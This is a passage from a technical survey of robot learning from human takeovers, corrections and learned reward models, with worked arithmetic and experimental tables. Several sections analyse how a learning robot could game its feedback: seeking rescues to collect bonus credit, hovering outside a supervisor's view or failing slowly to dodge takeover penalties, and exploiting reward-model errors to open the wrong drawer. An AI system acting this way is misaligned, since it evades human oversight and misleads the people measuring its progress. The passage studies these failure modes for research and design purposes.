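| | Robot that usually failed | Robot that usually succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

People also stepped in about a second earlier with the competent robot, as long as its motion was legible or predictable. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt. Legible motion had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether a correction was necessary, but the study had only ten people in each condition and could have missed a modest effect.

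The same motion may or may not lead to a takeover, depending on what the robot did in the previous hour. The supervisor's behavior will also change as the robot improves, and a rise in unnecessary takeovers may look like new mistakes by the robot.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald describe the full dataset of 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026). Only about a quarter of the corrections came before the arm had completed 90% of its path, which is why the later study could use just 876. They found that timing helped a program guess the goal from the first moments of a takeover, if the takeover came before the 90% mark. Once the person had let go of the arm, timing added nothing, because people released it very close to where they wanted the block.

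### Takeovers follow stalled progress

Late takeovers would make sense if people react to a lack of progress over time. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, tested this by having eight people supervise a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. They first trained a reference policy for each task, which gave them an estimate V*(s) of how close any state is to success. The robot's individual actions were about as good just before takeovers as at other times, but its progress over the preceding steps was lower. This suggests a simple rule:

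P(takeover) = α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise

Here k is the number of steps the person looks back, δ is the least progress they accept, and α is larger than β. On held-out data, the rule predicted 61% of takeovers, compared with 45% for a rule based on the quality of the current action. But a takeover happened at only 17.5% of the moments when the rule predicted one. People let many stalls pass, or stepped in for reasons V* doesn't measure.

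The researchers also checked whether the takeovers helped. According to the reference values, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. The lowest rate is close to chance. In 30.1% of takeovers, the arm ended up further from success than when the person took control.

These participants had operated robots remotely before, but they were watching two camera views and steering with a desktop controller that couldn't rotate the gripper, so some of the errors probably come from the equipment. The reference values also measure only how soon the task will succeed. They count a longer route as a mistake even if someone takes it to keep the arm away from something. The percentages therefore show how often people moved the task closer to success, which may differ from how often they improved the motion by their own standards.

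### A bonus instead of an instruction

If nearly half of some people's corrections are worse than the robot's own action, copying them all is a poor idea. Q-OIL treats them as suggestions that the robot should try. It is a form of reinforcement learning, so the robot also receives a task reward, in this case a point for success. The robot keeps two estimates of future reward:

Q_task(s, a) ← r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

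Q_opt(s, a) ← r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

where r is the task reward, γ is the discount factor, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The bonus b applies only to steps in which the person was in control. The robot chooses actions that score well on Q_opt, so it tends to try what the person did. As it improves, takeovers become a smaller share of its experience and the bonus matters less. The policy also imitates the person's actions slightly, with a fixed weight of about 0.1.

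Keeping two estimates stops the robot from learning to get into trouble so that someone takes over. Suppose b is 0.5, γ is 0.99, and the robot has no task reward yet. With a single estimate, the person's first step is worth at least 0.5, so the robot's step just before it is worth at least 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. With two estimates, that earlier step is worth 0, because its value depends on Q_task, which never includes the bonus. When the researchers raised the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 in simulation, success held steady with two estimates but fell with one.

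They also used the method to improve a vision-language-action model controlling two real arms. The comparison was the same method without the bonus.

| Task | Success with the bonus | Success without it | Share of training under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50% | 0% | 18.1%, against 25.2% without |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 70% | 30% | 10.7%, against 23.8% without |

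The pouring figures come from only ten attempts each. On three tasks with a single real arm, success was 10 to 50% higher than with competing methods, and the supervisor intervened almost 30% less, though one person supervised all the training. When simulated supervisors were perfect, methods that copied them were competitive, so the advantage depends on people making mistakes.

Q-OIL can tolerate bad corrections because the task reward eventually shows which suggestions worked. Relying on the task reward also limits what people can teach the robot. If someone keeps straightening the coffee cup but the task reward depends only on whether the cup arrives, the robot has little lasting incentive to keep it straight once the takeovers stop.

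### What silence is worth

Several of these methods, and the full version of MEReQ, learn from the steps in which nobody intervened. Wang and colleagues' 2025 experiment makes it possible to estimate how much a lack of correction means, because the researchers knew where the arm was heading in every attempt. For an average person's 64 attempts, the rates in the earlier table give:

| | Robot that usually failed | Robot that usually succeeded |
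|---|---|---|
| Failures left uncorrected | 5.4 of 48 | 0.4 of 16 |
| Successes left alone | 15.7 of 16 | 43.3 of 48 |
| Share of uncorrected attempts that were failures | 26% | 1% |

(The paper itself gives 4.1% and 7.1% for the last row and concludes that silence is less reliable with a competent robot. Those figures don't fit its other rates, which imply the opposite.)

Participants caught almost nine in ten of the bad robot's failures, but a quarter of the attempts they left uncorrected, and so seemed to approve, were still failures. Most robots that need to learn from corrections are closer to this case. The participants were also attentive, and apparently had a bonus at stake. If they had looked away for half of the attempts, 63% of the bad robot's uncorrected attempts would have been failures.

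Someone who is paying attention may still take over late. In the coffee log, suppose the cup was already too high at second 1, but the robot marks only the last second before the takeover as bad. Seconds 1 and 2 then count as good. Marking more steps as bad fixes this, but with a faster person it would also mark steps that were fine. Spencer and colleagues could choose 15 steps because they knew how far ahead the car planned. In the block experiment, a person who wanted a different hole typically let the arm travel more than 90% of the way to the wrong one, so a short window would label most of that movement good enough.

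A different error is to mistake what a person tolerates for what they want. Someone who would like the cup at 10 cm may not bother to intervene until it passes 35 cm, so their silence at 30 cm shows only that 30 cm is acceptable. Expert Intervention Learning avoids this error because it only requires uncorrected steps to score above the threshold. A method that treats those steps as demonstrations would learn that the person wants 30 cm. Spencer and colleagues varied the tolerance of a simulated expert and found that an intermediate level worked best. A very tolerant expert gave the robot almost nothing to learn from, while a very strict one spent more time intervening and kept the robot from making mistakes it could learn from.

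They also tried an expert with an erratic threshold, a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar scenes in a racing game. Performance improved quickly at first and then plateaued. HG-DAgger also plateaued even though it ignores uncorrected steps, so ignoring them doesn't protect a robot from an inconsistent supervisor.

### How strong a claim a takeover supports

The safest conclusion from a takeover is that the person expected to do better than the robot by enough to justify the effort. Even so, the robot may have been about to succeed, as it was in the 9.8% of good placements that people interrupted.

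Most methods assume at least that the person's motion was better than what the robot would have done. In the Q-OIL study, this was false for 30 to 48% of corrections, judged by progress on the task. The stronger assumption, that the person showed what they want, sometimes holds for part of a takeover. When people moved a block to a hole and let go, they released it almost exactly where they wanted it, even if the route was clumsy.

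The error rate determines how fast a robot should learn. Suppose the coffee robot assigns equal probability to the person wanting the cup lower or higher, and then the person lowers the cup in every takeover.

| How often takeovers go the right way | Belief in "lower" after one | After five |
|---|---|---|
| 51.8% | 51.8% | 59% |
| 69.9% | 69.9% | 99% |

The last column assumes that errors in the takeovers are independent. If the controller makes it easier to lower the arm than to raise it, all five takeovers may share the same error, and the robot's confidence should be much lower than 99%.

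## Combining takeovers with a task reward

A robot that is also told whether it finished the task can use that result to check unreliable takeovers. Many recent systems therefore combine a partly trained robot policy, a person who takes over when the robot gets into trouble, and a task reward, usually 1 point for success and 0 otherwise. The robot practices on real hardware, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy so that it succeeds more often. The policy may start from a few dozen demonstrations or from a pretrained vision-language-action model, as in ConRFT and HAPO, which *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes. Q-OIL, from the previous section, is also a system of this kind.

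In these systems, the person changes the policy and the robot's estimates of future reward, but the task reward stays fixed. So, as with Q-OIL, the robot's objective never includes a preference that the task reward ignores, such as keeping the cup level.

### Takeovers as extra data

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, introduced HIL-SERL, which later papers often use as their comparison. It works in four steps:

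1. The operator steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images, and its verdict becomes the reward.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practices, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or heads for trouble.
4. The robot stores every step in one memory and copies the human steps into a second memory, which also holds the demonstrations. Each update draws equally from both, so even rare takeovers have a large influence.

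The updates give an action a high value only if it tends to lead to success, even when the person chose that action. This allows the robot to become better than its operator.

On 12 tasks and subtasks, such as inserting computer memory and threading a timing belt, HIL-SERL reached 100% success, mostly within 2.5 hours of training. Policies that imitated people averaged 49.7%. On ten of the tasks, these policies were trained with HG-DAgger, using the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers, and averaged 54%. Most of the gap therefore comes from how the robot used the human data. HIL-SERL's robots also took 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies, because discounting favors early success.

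The takeovers mattered a lot for some tasks. When the researchers replaced them with 200 demonstrations, success fell to 48% for inserting memory and 0% for assembling a car dashboard. Success stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan, a quick motion that is hard to interrupt usefully.

The classifier was usually more than 95% accurate, but it can still give many false rewards early in training. Suppose the robot succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts and the classifier misjudges 5% of both successes and failures. It rewards 9.5 successes and 4.5 failures on average, so about a third of the rewards are false. Luo and colleagues sometimes collect extra examples to fix such errors. Adding these examples is how a person can change the reward in HIL-SERL, separately from taking over.

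### Credit for being rescued

Storing takeovers as ordinary data can also reward the robot for its mistakes. Suppose the coffee arm swings the cup toward the laptop, and the person takes over and puts the cup on the table 20 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.97, a success 20 steps away is worth 0.97²⁰ = 0.54. The value the robot assigns to the swing can rise to almost that much, even though the swing caused the problem. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these inflate the value estimates and can make training unstable.

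Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to remove this undeserved credit in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. Their method, PACT, uses the demonstrations to train a small network that estimates how much of the task is complete. After a takeover, the program searches the robot's earlier steps for a stretch where this estimate fell. It then compares the values of the person's action at the takeover and the action the robot proposed. If the robot's action has the higher value, say 0.54 against 0.44, the program subtracts the difference of 0.10 from the training target for the last step of that stretch, and less from earlier steps. PACT also moves the policy directly toward the person's action and away from the robot's.

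If the person's action already has the higher value, the program subtracts nothing. For example, if the robot's swing toward the laptop had a value of 0.54 and the person's action had a value of 0.56, the swing's value would stay too high.

Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real arm.

| Average over five tasks | HIL-SERL | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 58.0% | 82.5% |
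| Share of steps under human control | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Training time | 81 minutes | 63 minutes |

HIL-SERL did much worse here than in its own paper, but the tasks and training times differed. PACT also assumes the person's action is better than the robot's, which was often false in the Q-OIL study.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, make the strength of this preference depend on the task reward. Their method also moves the policy toward the person's action and away from the one the person rejected, but it multiplies the update by a gate between 0 and 1. In states where the person took over, the gate learns to match

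g = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, robot's current action)]))

As the robot improves, the value of its own action approaches that of the person's action, and the gate g falls. In states the robot handled alone, training pushes g toward 0. With success worth 1 point, the two action values should differ by at most about 1, so the target for g stays roughly between 0.27 and 0.73. The person's preference therefore keeps some influence even if the task reward favors the robot's action.

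Combining takeovers with a task reward helps when the person cares about how the robot succeeds. In one task, the robot had to press a bell from above, because coming from the side could tip it over. Policies trained without preferences favored quick contact and often moved sideways near the bell, while the policy trained with them approached more safely. Mo and colleagues report faster learning and less human effort than with earlier methods on three real tasks. But the preference for a vertical approach exists only in the policy and its training data, so a new policy trained on the reward alone could learn the sideways motion again.

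### The takeover as the reward

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) drops the task reward. The robot's last step before a takeover scores −1 and every other step scores 0, so the robot learns to avoid situations where the person would take over. If it only copied the takeovers, it would have no reason to avoid those situations. The person only has to notice when the robot is doing badly, which is often easier than doing the task well.

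The experiments tested this with simulated experts who were bad at the task. In one condition, the expert intervened when an accurate value function rated the robot's action as worse than the expert's. In another, the expert intervened at random. Scores for the walking and hopping robots are normalized so that 100 is the reference level, and scores for the hand are success rates.

| Task and expert's own level | RLIF, informed takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
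|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping robot, about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, about 10% | 64% | 28% | 29% |

The informed expert is an unusual supervisor because it has poor skills but excellent judgment. When the researchers replaced the walking robot's value function with a much worse one, the robot's score fell from 103 to 34. With a human operator supervising, a real robot arm learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and it succeeded in all 20 test attempts. The arm also unfolded a cloth in 95% of attempts.

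*RLIF* also proves a limit on how much worse the learned policy can be than the best one. The proof assumes that a takeover is likely when the robot's action is worse than the reference by more than a fixed tolerance, and unlikely otherwise. This assumption fails if the supervisor watches some places more closely than others.

### When avoiding the person pays

Suppose someone watches the coffee arm closely near the laptop and pays little attention elsewhere. The arm is still learning. If it heads for the table, the cup gets there in 30% of attempts, with or without help, and the person takes over in 60%. The arm could also hover outside the watched area until time runs out, which nobody interrupts. (These numbers are invented.)

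| What the arm earns on average | Heads for the table | Hovers |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per takeover, no task reward | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1 for success, −1 per takeover | 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 | 0 |
| 1 for success, −0.1 per takeover | 0.3 − 0.06 = 0.24 | 0 |

With no task reward, hovering is the best behavior. Adding a task reward helps only if the penalty is small enough, which here means below 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 points.

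The arm can also score higher by failing slowly. With RLIF's discount factor of 0.99, a takeover at step 10 subtracts 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90 points, but one at step 40 subtracts only 0.67. Attempts on the real arm lasted at most 50 steps, so an arm that moved slowly enough to avoid a takeover until then would lose no points.

A supervisor can prevent this by taking over when the arm stalls. If the supervisor interrupts hovering 80% of the time, hovering earns −0.8 and heading for the table becomes the better choice, even without a task reward. But people in the Q-OIL study didn't take over during many stalls.

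### A small penalty and a direct lesson

*Res-HIL* uses both the timing of a takeover and the person's actions. It starts with a policy that is trained on 20 demonstrations and then frozen. A second network adds a correction to each of this policy's actions. The correction starts at zero so that the robot doesn't get worse at the start. When the person takes over, the second network learns to output the difference between the person's action and the frozen policy's action.

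The reward accounts for the timing of a takeover by subtracting 0.05 points for the robot's last step before it, 0.03 for the step before that and 0.018 for the one before that. Only the first two takeovers in an attempt are penalized. The robot also gains 10 points if it succeeds and loses 2 if it fails.

This penalty isn't potential-based, so it could change which policy is best. But takeovers can subtract at most 2 × 0.098 = 0.196 points from an attempt, while success is worth 12 points more than failure. Ignoring discounting, trying the task is better than certain failure as long as the chance of success is above 0.196/12, or 1.6%. The coffee arm's 30% chance of success is well above that.

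Discounting, however, restores some incentive to delay failure. Res-HIL's discount factor is 0.97, so a failure at step 20 lowers the discounted return by 2 × 0.97²⁰ = 1.09 points, while one at step 60 lowers it by 0.32. The incentive comes from the failure penalty rather than the takeover penalty, and it matters mainly while the robot has almost no chance of success.

The table shows final success rates on a real arm after 20 minutes of training for the easy peg task and 45 minutes for the others.

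| Task | Frozen policy alone | HIL-SERL | Res-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, easy | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| Peg, hard | 28% | 94% | 96% |
| Inserting a lid | 44% | 84% | 100% |
| Routing a cable, two cameras | 46% | 0% | 88% |
| Routing a cable, three cameras | 70% | 0% | 100% |

Building on an existing policy helped most with the cable, a longer task that HIL-SERL had to learn as a whole. On the easy peg task, the full method reached 100% success in eight minutes. When the researchers removed the takeover penalty, the robot reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help. When they instead stopped it from learning directly from human actions, it reached only 20%.

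In the lid task, the robot was supposed to insert one edge before the other, because forcing the lid through the opening could damage the parts. HIL-SERL's robot sometimes pushed the lid straight through, probably because its reward registered where the lid ended up but not how it got there. It scored 84%, but would have scored 100% if those attempts had counted as successes.

### Corrections as limits on exploration

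People's corrections can also tell the robot where to experiment. *When, Where, and What to Correct* presents a method called ARC, in which a person adds small adjustments to a frozen policy's actions instead of taking full control. After eight to ten supervised attempts, the robot learns a residual policy in three parts:

- **When to act.** A classifier looks at the five states before each correction and learns to recognize that one is about to start. The residual policy acts only when this classifier is on.
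- **Where to search.** The arm has seven joints, but people's corrections mostly combined them in two or three ways, which accounted for 96% or more of the squared size of the corrections. The robot experiments only with these combinations.
- **What to do.** The robot practices without the person, and the task reward decides which adjustment it learns. The human corrections don't enter this training data.

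The researchers tested each method on 12 attempts per task.

| Successes out of 12 | Stacking trays | Inserting a marker | Stacking cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Copying the corrections | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| ARC | 12 | 7 | 8 |

The overall gain, from 33.3% to 75.0%, is large, but 12 attempts are too few to say much about the marker task alone. Copying the corrections made tray stacking worse. That method could move all seven joints freely, which may explain part of the difference. When the researchers restricted it to ARC's joint combinations, they compared only its motions, not its success. Its adjustments were typically 3.7 times as large as ARC's, and along the main direction they went the same way as ARC's only 38% of the time.

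The task reward therefore often led the robot away from what people had shown it. This is fine if they only wanted the robot to complete the task. But if they had taken over to keep a coffee cup level, the same procedure could override their corrections.

ARC also depends on when a particular operator chooses to step in. On the marker task, the classifier recognized only 17 of 36 corrections held out of its training data. Where nobody made a correction, the classifier will usually stay off, and the robot can't improve there even if its policy is wrong.

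### Which designs are exposed

RLIF's robot is the most likely to learn to avoid takeovers and fail slowly, because it gets no separate reward for finishing the task. Res-HIL keeps the takeover penalty too small to matter in most cases. PACT has no explicit penalty but lowers the value of some steps before a takeover, so it could cause the same problems to a lesser degree. In HIL-SERL, the robot may instead learn to seek takeovers, because it can get credit for situations in which a person rescues it. OHP-RL shares this problem because it also trains on human steps with the ordinary task reward. In ARC, the robot practices without a person present, so there are no takeovers to avoid or seek.

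The arithmetic shows that avoidance can increase a robot's total reward, but there is little evidence about how often robots learn it, and none of these experiments isolates it. The penalty didn't stop RLIF's real robots from learning both tasks, but their supervisor was an expert who stepped in whenever the policy seemed to be doing poorly. The low scores with random takeovers show that the timing must be informative, but a useless reward could produce low scores without any avoidance. In Res-HIL, the robot did better with the penalty than without it. The intervention rate alone can't be used to measure avoidance, because the rate falls both when a robot improves and when it hovers out of the way.

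### Replacing the handwritten reward with a learned one

HIL-SERL needs a new success detector for every task. A vision-language reward model can replace these detectors with one network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and returns a score for success or progress. The designer can then change the task by changing the instruction. But if the network stays frozen while the policy trains, the reward is still fixed. Its errors may also be harder to find than those in a handcrafted reward, because the network has no list of terms and weights to inspect.

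*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from HIL-SERL's, trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. It used a reward model called Robometer and, for comparison, the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. Before training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and only a wrong drawer in 14.1%.

| Reward during training | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
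|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

A designer who watched only the success rate would miss the problem with the first reward. The policies behaved similarly on a real arm, where training with Robometer raised the success rate from 10.8% to 17.5% but also raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

This can happen even if the model scores the right drawer higher. When training also penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point, the best new policy reweights outcomes much as residual Q-learning reweights actions. It multiplies each outcome's old probability by exp(score / τ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the scores are 0.60 for the right drawer, 0.55 for the wrong one and 0.10 for other failures, and τ is 0.5. (These scores are invented.)

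| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 31% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 46% |

Attempts on the wrong drawer become more common because most of the attempts they replace score even lower. In the real experiment, Robometer separated successes from failures well overall because many failures were easy to recognize, but its accuracy was close to chance at telling the right drawer from the wrong one.

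The researchers used the same reasoning to predict, before training, which of three block arrangements would lead a robot to stack the wrong block. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two. The researchers also found a fix for the drawer task, which was to redraw the images before scoring an attempt, with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place. Success then rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9.

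Takeovers alone wouldn't fix a flawed reward. If someone stops the arm each time it reaches for the wrong drawer, the policy gets useful data, but the reward model still gives that drawer a high score.

### How accurate the reward models are

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) surveyed 114 methods and tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best evaluators were good at comparing whole attempts. For three of them, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one at least three-quarters of the time, while a random choice would be right less than half the time.

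They were much worse at detecting setbacks during an attempt, such as a dropped object. The table shows how some of them performed with a single camera view.

| Reward model | Share of setbacks it detected | Share of its alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the video in order | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given two images at a time | 36% | 33% |
| VLAC-Cut | 27% | 28% |
| Robometer | 26% | 18% |
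| RoboReward (smaller version) | 4% | 21% |

GPT-6.1 Sol is a general-purpose model, and the others specialize in robots. Most of the models had particular trouble when a robot put an object in the wrong place, since a wrong placement looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction. None could report that the camera didn't show enough to judge.

Robometer did fairly well on one of these tests. Few failed attempts with ineffective motions or broken instructions scored as high as a typical success. But the drawer experiment shows that training can make a rare error common, so this result offers limited reassurance. Liang and colleagues conclude that the best models are good enough to select or filter attempts, but none is yet reliable enough to reward a policy at every step.

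Other tests found even more missed failures. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, tested four reward models on 30 successful and 30 failed attempts at precise tasks. The models recognized 26 to 30 of the successes but only 1 to 14 of the failures. The researchers' own method classified all 60 attempts correctly without a learned reward. It links similar states from recorded attempts, including takeovers, and counts the fewest steps from each state to a known success. The robot then copies only the actions that bring it closer to success.

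Checking the evidence more carefully can also help. In *ARS* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a general-purpose model lists the events in a video, and a second copy inspects the images again before assigning any progress. The researchers paired 500 simulated videos with instructions that named the wrong object, so the correct progress was zero throughout. ARS's score correctly did not rise during 92% of the videos' length, compared with only 24% for Robometer's. With correct instructions, both scores rose almost perfectly in step with time, so a test on successful videos alone would not have shown the difference.

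On a replica of a washing-machine assembly line, a robot that learned only from demonstrations succeeded in 58.0% of its attempts to fasten screws. The success rate rose to 81.5% when the robot also learned from other recorded attempts, using ARS to select the useful parts. Some of that gain may come from the additional data. ARS uses later images to determine what happened earlier, so it is better suited to evaluating finished recordings than to providing rewards live.

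## Testing whether the robot learned the right reward

Researchers usually can't directly observe the reward a person has in mind, so they use indirect measures to judge what a robot has learned, such as the quality of its path or how often people still intervene. Most of these measures can improve even when the robot has learned the wrong reward.

### Regret and agreement between weights

Regret depends on which of the robot's paths the researcher examines. Losey and colleagues calculate two versions:

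final regret = θ·Φ(ξ_best) − θ·Φ(ξ_planned)

executed regret = θ·Φ(ξ_best) − θ·Φ(ξ_followed)

Here θ contains the person's true weights, ξ_best is the best path under them, and ξ_planned is the path the robot plans with its final weights. ξ_followed is the path the arm took during the corrections. Executed regret can be low even if the robot learned nothing, because the person may have pushed the arm along the right path. Final regret excludes that help, so it is the better measure of learning.

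A researcher who knows θ can also compare it with the robot's estimate, θ̂. Losey and colleagues use the dot product θ·θ̂, but doubling every weight in θ̂ doubles this number without changing the robot's behavior. Dividing by the lengths of both weight vectors fixes this and gives a score from −1 to 1. The distance between the two vectors is a poor measure. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that rewards can be far apart and still rank all policies the same way, or close together and rank them in opposite orders. For example, weights of 0.001 and −0.001 on height are nearly equal, but the first makes the robot raise the cup and the second makes the robot lower it.

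The push that lowered the coffee cup and accidentally tilted it shows what these measures can miss. Suppose the person's weights are 0.2 for a short path, 0.3 for closeness to the table and 0.02 for uprightness.

| | Before the push | After the push |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between weights (1 is perfect) | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Final regret | 0.110 | 0.006 |
| Robot's weight on uprightness | 0.02 | −0.03 |

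Both measures improved, although the robot now prefers a tilted cup. The tilt barely affects regret because its weight is only 0.02. If the person cares more about spilled coffee than that weight implies, the researcher's "true" weights are wrong, and so is the regret calculated from them. Losey and colleagues also counted how often each weight moved in the wrong direction, which would reveal the robot's mistake about tilt.

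### When a tired supervisor looks like a better robot

Counting corrections doesn't require knowing θ. But a low count may mean either that the robot has learned or the person has given up, as some participants did in the StROL study. A high count may include corrections that only undo what the robot learned from earlier ones.

The intervention rate is just as ambiguous. Chen and colleagues made it their main measure for MEReQ because they couldn't observe a real person's reward. Suppose the coffee robot never learns and keeps planning the high path, which scores 0.4 below the low one under the person's weights. Each takeover lasts half the trip and, for simplicity, saves the full 0.4 points. The supervisor is alert at first, but later gets tired and lets most trips pass without taking over.

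| | Alert supervisor | Tired supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with a takeover | 60% | 10% |
| Intervention rate | 30% | 5% |
| Final regret | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average executed regret | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The robot has learned nothing and the trips are going worse, even though the intervention rate suggests great progress. A training run with a target intervention rate of 5% would end here. To detect this problem, a researcher can occasionally have the robot repeat a trip that the supervisor interrupted earlier and see whether the supervisor interrupts it again.

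Policies with similar intervention rates can also differ widely in quality, as they did in the simulated bottle task. Chen and colleagues compared the range of values each feature took under each robot policy with its range under the expert. HG-DAgger matched the expert about as closely as MEReQ did in the tool's distance from the bottle, but much less closely in how sharply the arm accelerated.

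### Who gives the corrections

The choice of test subjects determines which errors a test can find.

| Who gives the corrections | Can the researcher calculate regret? | Errors the test can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people who follow the robot's own model | Yes | Wrong assumptions about how people behave |
| Expert programs with a known reward | Yes | Fatigue, inconsistency, and takeovers for reasons outside the program's rules |
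| Participants with an assigned preference | Yes | Concerns nobody assigned, and people's trouble working out what they want |
| Participants with their own wishes | No | Mistakes people don't notice, or that appear only in scenes they never see |

Simulated people are most useful when their behavior violates the robot's assumptions. For example, updating one weight at a time showed an advantage only when the simulated pushes were noisy and biased. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) included simulated teachers who sometimes followed none of the teaching strategies in the robot's model. A robot that considered several strategies still lost less reward than one that assumed a single strategy.

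Missing features can change which method performs best. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey had simulated people teach a real robot arm tasks such as carrying a cup upright. They compared their method, which trains a neural network as the reward, with coactive learning and the feature-trace method. Their method beat both when the robot was missing one or more relevant features, but ended up no better, and sometimes worse, when the robot had them all.

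Mehta and Losey also tested their method on 15 people, each of whom taught one assigned task. Assigning the task let the researchers calculate regret, but it meant participants didn't have to work out what they wanted. Showing participants the desired path, as Losey and colleagues did, makes teaching easier still.

If participants teach the robot their own preferences, the researcher can first ask them to compare a varied set of paths. The robot doesn't learn from these comparisons, so the researcher can use them to check the learned reward.

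### Comparing rewards directly

Good behavior in one scene is weak evidence that the reward is right. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that ranks the best of three outcomes correctly but swaps the other two. If the coffee robot made this mistake about three places to put the cup, it would choose the best place when it was available, but the worst when only the other two were free.

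| Where the cup ends up | Person's reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coaster | 3 | 3 |
| Bare table | 2 | 1 |
| Laptop | 1 | 2 |

When a coaster is available, the robot uses it and has zero regret. If someone removes the coaster, the robot puts the cup on the laptop.

Gleave and colleagues' EPIC distance compares two rewards without training a policy on either. It removes any potential-based shaping from both, then calculates their correlation ρ over a chosen sample of moves:

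distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

A distance of 0 means the rewards match on that sample, apart from shaping and scale, and 1 means they are exact opposites. In this example the rewards depend only on where the cup ends up, so removing the shaping subtracts a constant from each. The person's rewards differ from their average by 1, 0 and −1, and the learned ones by 1, −1 and 0. If each outcome counts equally, ρ and the distance are both 0.5.

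The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the alignment score from the Lunar Lander study, counts pairs instead. The two rewards agree on two of the three pairs and disagree on one, so the score is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33, where 1 is perfect. Both measures reveal an error that regret misses whenever there is a coaster.

The EPIC distance depends on which moves are sampled. If 80% of the sampled moves end at the coaster and 10% at each of the other places, the distance drops from 0.5 to 0.35, although neither reward has changed. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret, even if the effects of actions change. But the limit is proportional to a number K, which is large if the best policies often make moves that are rare in the sample. On a grid with 100 squares and four actions, sampling all moves equally guarantees only that K is at most 40,000.

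Skalse and colleagues object that this proof covers only the best policies. They show that EPIC does not limit worst-case regret as they define it, while their own STARC distances do. Computing STARC distances requires knowing how actions change the environment, so the results apply to one environment rather than to any environment.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC can also give misleading results for a learned reward because it may compare rewards on moves unlike any in the training data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows how common such moves can be. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 conceivable moves from one square to another, but a robot that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them.

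All these distances need the true reward to measure a learned reward's error, so they suit simulations but not a person's kitchen. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient needs only the person's rankings. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues tested it by asking 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the hungry-and-thirsty grid task. The practitioners picked the reward that led to better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. The rankings used in the test came from the task's own measure of success, so they were more consistent than a person's would be.

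The coefficient weighs every pair equally, which can make a serious error look small. The driving reward that ranks a car that crashes on one trip in ten above a parked car still scores 0.67, because it ranks five of the six pairs correctly.

The number of comparisons needed varies. In the grid task, scores based on 12 trajectories closely tracked scores based on 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used up to 400 preferences from a racing game and found that the score predicted success reliably only with enough of them. Its main experiments had collected at most 40. The comparisons must also be new to the robot, especially now that Muslimani and colleagues have shown how to train a reward to maximize this score directly.

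### A test procedure

The easiest test is to replay logged corrections, including some that the robot didn't learn from, and check that the learned reward scores each corrected path above the original plan. This catches errors such as a reversed sign or a badly scaled feature. But the reward that scores a tilted cup above an upright one would also pass, because its closeness and uprightness terms alone give the corrected path 0.060 and the original plan 0.012.

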